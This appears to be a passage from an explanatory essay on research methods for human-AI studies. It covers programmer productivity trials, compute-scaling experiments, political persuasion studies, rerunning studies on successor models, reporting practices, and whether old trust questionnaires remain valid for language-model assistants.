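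For these reasons, METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) explores how much of the speedup selection might have hidden. It starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and deliberately assumes high values for the missing tasks and programmers, which raises the estimate to 20%. The paper does not present 20% as a best guess.

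The refusals do not prove that AI saves time. Programmers in the first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so a strong preference for working with AI could reflect the same mistake. The preference could also mean that AI makes the work more pleasant. Some programmers in the first trial said that using it took less effort.

Some findings from the first trial may go out of date faster than others. METR now thinks AI likely speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, so the 19% slowdown is best read as a result about the tools of that period. The finding that programmers misjudged their own speed may last longer, as Iacono's ranking would predict, and METR still treats programmers' estimates as unreliable. But the follow-up provides no new comparison of programmers' perceived and actual speed. The trial's design has also become harder to use, because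 it depends on programmers who are willing to do half of their tasks without AI.

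## How can a study stay useful after its model is replaced?

Researchers can make a study's result less dependent on a single model by testing many models at once, showing all participants the same prepared advice, keeping a copy of the model, or repeating part of the study on a successor. Each approach adds expense or makes the study less realistic, and users can still change over time.

### Testing many models at once

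If researchers randomly assign people to models of differing ability, they can estimate how a result changes as models improve. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave each of 300 professional translators one of 13 language models or no AI. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, which is a rough guide to their ability. For every tenfold increase in compute, translators finished 12.3% faster and the quality of their work rose by 0.18 standard deviations.

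Merali (2025) repeated the design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, but the quality of their work did not rise with the model's compute. On analytical tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 out of 7. Models working alone gained about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the strongest averaged above 6. But people who used a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. They improved on the weakest models' work and made the strongest models' work worse, even though a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay.

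A study of one model would have missed this pattern. By contrast, the finding that AI raises people's grades by about 0.8 points seems to hold across the range of models.

Such a slope depends on only 13 models, however many people take part. In the second experiment, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less time per task, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect (p ≈ 0.31).

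Compute can also be a poor measure of ability. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models tried to change people's minds on political issues. The table shows how much further opinions moved, in points on a 100-point scale, for each tenfold increase in compute.

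| Models | Extra persuasion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Developers differ in how they train their models after the initial, most expensive stage. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers considered equal in scale differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points that the overall slope predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. Researchers could probably predict the effect of a new commercial model better by measuring how well it does the task alone, as Merali did, than by using compute.

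These designs need many participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that testing an interaction, such as whether an effect differs between two models, takes about four times as many people as testing the effect itself. If 200 people are enough to show that explanations increase agreement with an assistant, researchers may need 800 to show that the increase is larger with one model than another.

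### Extending a slope too far

Suppose a translator using a weak model takes ten minutes to translate a text, and a tenfold increase in compute saves 12.3% of that time. Each further tenfold increase might save another 1.23 minutes, or 12.3% of the remaining time.

| Tenfold increases in compute | Minutes, if each saves 1.23 minutes | Minutes, if each saves 12.3% of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
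| 2 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 3.5 |

After two increases, the predictions differ by about nine seconds, which ordinary variation between translators would hide. After eight, they differ by more than three minutes, and a ninth would make the first prediction negative. An experiment covering only the first two increases could not show which prediction to use for the eighth.

Merali took this kind of risk in the 2025 paper. From models released over about three years, Merali estimated that each year of progress cut task time by 8%, then extended that trend to forecast a 20% rise in American productivity over ten years. An earlier forecast, based on the translation experiment, was at least 6.9%. The two forecasts used different tasks and assumptions, but the estimate nearly tripled in a year, so it is a weak guide to the next ten years. Merali also seems to have included people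 without AI in the trend, as if they had a model from November 2022. If so, part of the 8% comes from having any AI at all rather than a newer model.

A slope can also flatten for reasons that are easy to miss. The earlier *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested single messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, so extra size adds little once a model can do both.

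### Preparing the advice in advance

Researchers can avoid depending on a live model by writing the advice themselves and varying one thing about it, as Kim and colleagues did with their fictional assistant Theta. They can vary the source, the wording or the accuracy. For example, *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that the country people thought a model came from made no difference to persuasion. That result could change if attitudes to those countries change, but a more capable model alone would not make it out of date.

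Varying an assistant's accuracy is especially useful because newer models are likely to differ in it. Suppose a study tests assistants that are right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, and people accept 50%, 60% and 70% of their wrong answers, respectively. A reader whose own assistant is right 90% of the time could interpolate and expect people to accept about 67% of its wrong answers, even though nobody had tested it. People would then accept about seven wrong answers per 100 answers, compared with 20 from the least accurate assistant.

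The main drawback of prepared text is that it leaves out conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a prepared 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. An experiment with only the prepared messages would have found about 71% of the conversational effect for GPT-4o and 66% for GPT-4.5. Prepared text also keeps the style and typical mistakes of the year it was written.

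Shaw and Nave's design is a compromise that combines a live chat with planted wrong answers. Other researchers could repeat the experiment on a newer model and keep the accuracy the same, although the wording of the answers would differ.

### Keeping the old model and testing the new one

Open-weight models remain available after their developers stop supporting them, and they can be good enough for some purposes. A small Llama model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o after Hackenburg and colleagues added a system for picking the most persuasive of several replies. To repeat an experiment exactly, researchers would also have to keep the hidden instructions, settings and interface.

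Few people may still use the preserved model, but researchers can compare its successor with it. Suppose 60% of participants in 2025 follow a model's wrong advice. In 2027, the researchers recruit similar people and randomly assign them to the same model or its successor. If 50% follow the old model's wrong advice and 40% follow the successor's, about ten points of the 20-point fall come from changes in people or their circumstances, and ten from the change of model. Researchers who tested only the successor might attribute all 20 points to the model.

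Rerunning a study on newer models before publication can change its conclusions. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, adapted the experiments of Castelo and Dietvorst to test whether language models themselves favour people or algorithms. They tested eight models in mid-2024 and six newer ones in January 2026, and reported both sets of results.

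| Test | Eight models, 2024 | Six newer models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate trust in a human expert and an algorithm, out of 100 | All rated the expert higher, by 5 to 31 points on average | Ratings about equal on average; only GPT-5 showed a significant gap, in favour of the algorithm |
| See the records of an expert and an algorithm, one 90% accurate and one 50%, then bet on one | Most favoured the algorithm, often even when it was worse | Usually chose the more accurate one; the preference for algorithms was weaker and not quite significant (p = 0.06) |
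| Compare larger and smaller models | Larger ones picked the more accurate forecaster more often | Same pattern |

The first test's main result had disappeared in about 18 months, and the second's had weakened. Only the comparison between larger and smaller models held. In one further check, the researchers had to use a different Claude model because the original was no longer available.

Rerunning an experiment on people costs much more, and a cheap rerun with few participants can mislead. With 50 people in each group, only a difference above about 0.4 standard deviations would be statistically significant, so a rerun that found no significant change could have missed a moderate one.

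### What researchers should report

Researchers who can't afford a rerun can still help readers judge how far a result applies. Iacono proposes six practices:

1. State whether the paper records a single moment, describes what current models can do, describes how a product behaves, or reports something about people that should outlast the model.
2. Publish "Model Facts", including the exact version, test dates, hidden instructions, settings and tools.
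3. When a journal accepts the paper, add a note on relevant models released since the tests and the conclusions they might affect.
4. If a central claim is important and likely to change, choose a small set of revealing cases in advance and rerun them on a successor. Iacono calls this a "sentinel bridge".
5. Leave the original analysis intact and publish updates as dated additions, including any that weaken it.
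6. Decide what will prompt the next review, such as the model's retirement, and name the model and date whenever stating a result.

Nobody has yet shown that a small rerun predicts the results of a full one. The second practice can also be impossible with consumer products. Iacono, who used ChatGPT to help produce the audit, tried to follow the rules but could not report the exact version because ChatGPT did not show it.

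*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, lists dozens of threats to a trial's validity. Those in the table are especially relevant when models and users change quickly.

| Threat | Example |
|---|---|
| Only one version of the treatment | Researchers test GPT-4 and draw conclusions about "AI assistance" |
| Model version drift | A developer updates the model mid-study, so early and late participants use different systems |
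| Contamination | People in the group without AI start using it anyway |
| Outside events | A major new model comes out during the trial and changes how the comparison group works |
| Novelty | People do better at first because the tool is exciting, and the benefit then fades |
| A measure that changes meaning | Syntax, logic and debugging are separate skills without AI, but with AI they may merge into whether someone finishes the task |

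Researchers can prevent drift by fixing the model version, and can detect contamination by recording which tools people use.

The guidelines also recommend stating the people, task, comparison and period in the main claim. For Qazi's trial, that claim might be that in mid-2025, among 44 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, flawed GPT-4o recommendations lowered scores on six written cases by 14.0 points compared with sound recommendations. Applying the result to other physicians, tasks or models would require more evidence.

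### Do old trust questionnaires still measure the same thing?

Two studies can use the same questionnaire and still measure different things. In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published 12 statements about trust in automation, such as "The system is reliable" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 to 7. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues describe it in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024) as by far the most common trust questionnaire in research on people and AI. They cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the questionnaires they borrow, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". They say researchers rarely check whether the altered version still works.

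The same words may also mean something different for a conversational assistant. A reliable alarm sounds when there is a fault and stays silent when there isn't. Calling an assistant reliable could mean that it gives correct answers, is always available, or gives the same answer when asked the same question twice.

A questionnaire has measurement invariance across two systems if people who trust both systems equally give the same answers about both. Researchers first check whether the same statements group together for each system, then whether each statement is as closely related to trust for one system as for the other, and finally whether people with equal trust give each statement the same average rating for both. If the last check fails, a difference in average scores may not reflect a difference in trust.

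For example, suppose people trust an alarm and an assistant equally, but rate the assistant one point lower on three of the 12 statements because they interpret the words differently. Its average score would be 0.25 points lower. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) found a standard deviation of 1.19 for a virtual assistant. With that standard deviation, the difference would be an effect size (d) of about 0.2, as large as many real effects in this literature.

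Validation studies partly support the old questionnaire. McGrath and colleagues had 270 Americans read short descriptions of a self-driving car, a medical app or a virtual assistant that helped choose a phone plan. People gave much higher trust scores when the system had performed well (d between 1.6 and 1.9), and the scores predicted whether they intended to use it. But the study took place in January 2023, and participants did not talk to a language model.

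Both validation studies found that the statements measure trust and distrust separately, whereas Jian and colleagues had treated them as opposite ends of one scale. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, 1,485 people rated trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems after observing interactions with them, and a single scale fitted the answers poorly. The distinction matters because researchers often reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12. Someone who finds an assistant dependable but is suspicious of its intent might give every statement a 6. Their average would be 4.3, close to the 4.0 of someone who has no strong opinion and answers 4 throughout.

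Newer questionnaires include feelings that Jian's 12 statements barely address. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a six-item scale, tested on 1,000 Americans, that separates emotional trust from reasoned trust. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found four dimensions of trust. Its questionnaire worked equally well for men and women but only partly so across nationalities, so comparisons between countries' average scores need care. These checks compared groups of people. A researcher comparing a 1990s alarm with ChatGPT would need to check whether the questionnaire works equally well for both systems.

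A result may fail to repeat with an adapted questionnaire even if trust has not changed. Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2026) surveyed 97 employees of a Swiss bank for *Trust in AI Revisited*, using questions adapted partly from an automation questionnaire. In an earlier study, how well students thought ChatGPT performed was the strongest predictor of their trust (0.38). The link was weaker among the bank staff (0.22) and not significant, but its 95% confidence interval (−0.03 to 0.48) includes the students' figure, so the two groups may not differ.

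### Judging an old finding

Someone applying an old finding to a new system can first identify the cause the finding depends on, then check whether the new system changes that cause, and then look for a direct test. Knowing the cause makes it easier to tell which tests are relevant.

Suppose a manager at an insurance company reads a 2008 study of clerks who used a program that flagged suspicious claims. The clerks accepted fewer of the program's mistakes after researchers told them it was wrong about one claim in ten. The manager wonders whether to add a similar notice to the language model assistant that the company's own clerks now use.

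According to the study, the notice worked because the clerks had believed the program was almost always right. The company's clerks may overestimate their assistant in the same way, so the cause could still be present. But the old program did only one job. The company's clerks use the assistant to summarise claims, answer questions about policies and draft letters, so a single error rate could mislead them.

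The manager should therefore look for an experiment in which researchers showed people a language model's error rate for a particular task and counted how often they accepted right and wrong answers. A survey showing that people like such notices would not be enough. Suppose a 2025 experiment found that a notice reduced acceptance of wrong summaries from 60% to 45%, and of right ones only from 90% to 88%. The developer has since replaced the model, but the result may still apply because participants read prepared summaries. It supports a notice about summaries, but is not evidence about letters or policy questions. The company would also have to measure the current model's error rate on its own claims, and measure it again after each update.

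If no such experiment exists, the company could run one using old claims. It would plant known errors in some of the summaries, show the notice to a random half of the clerks, and count how many errors each group caught and how many correct summaries each rejected.
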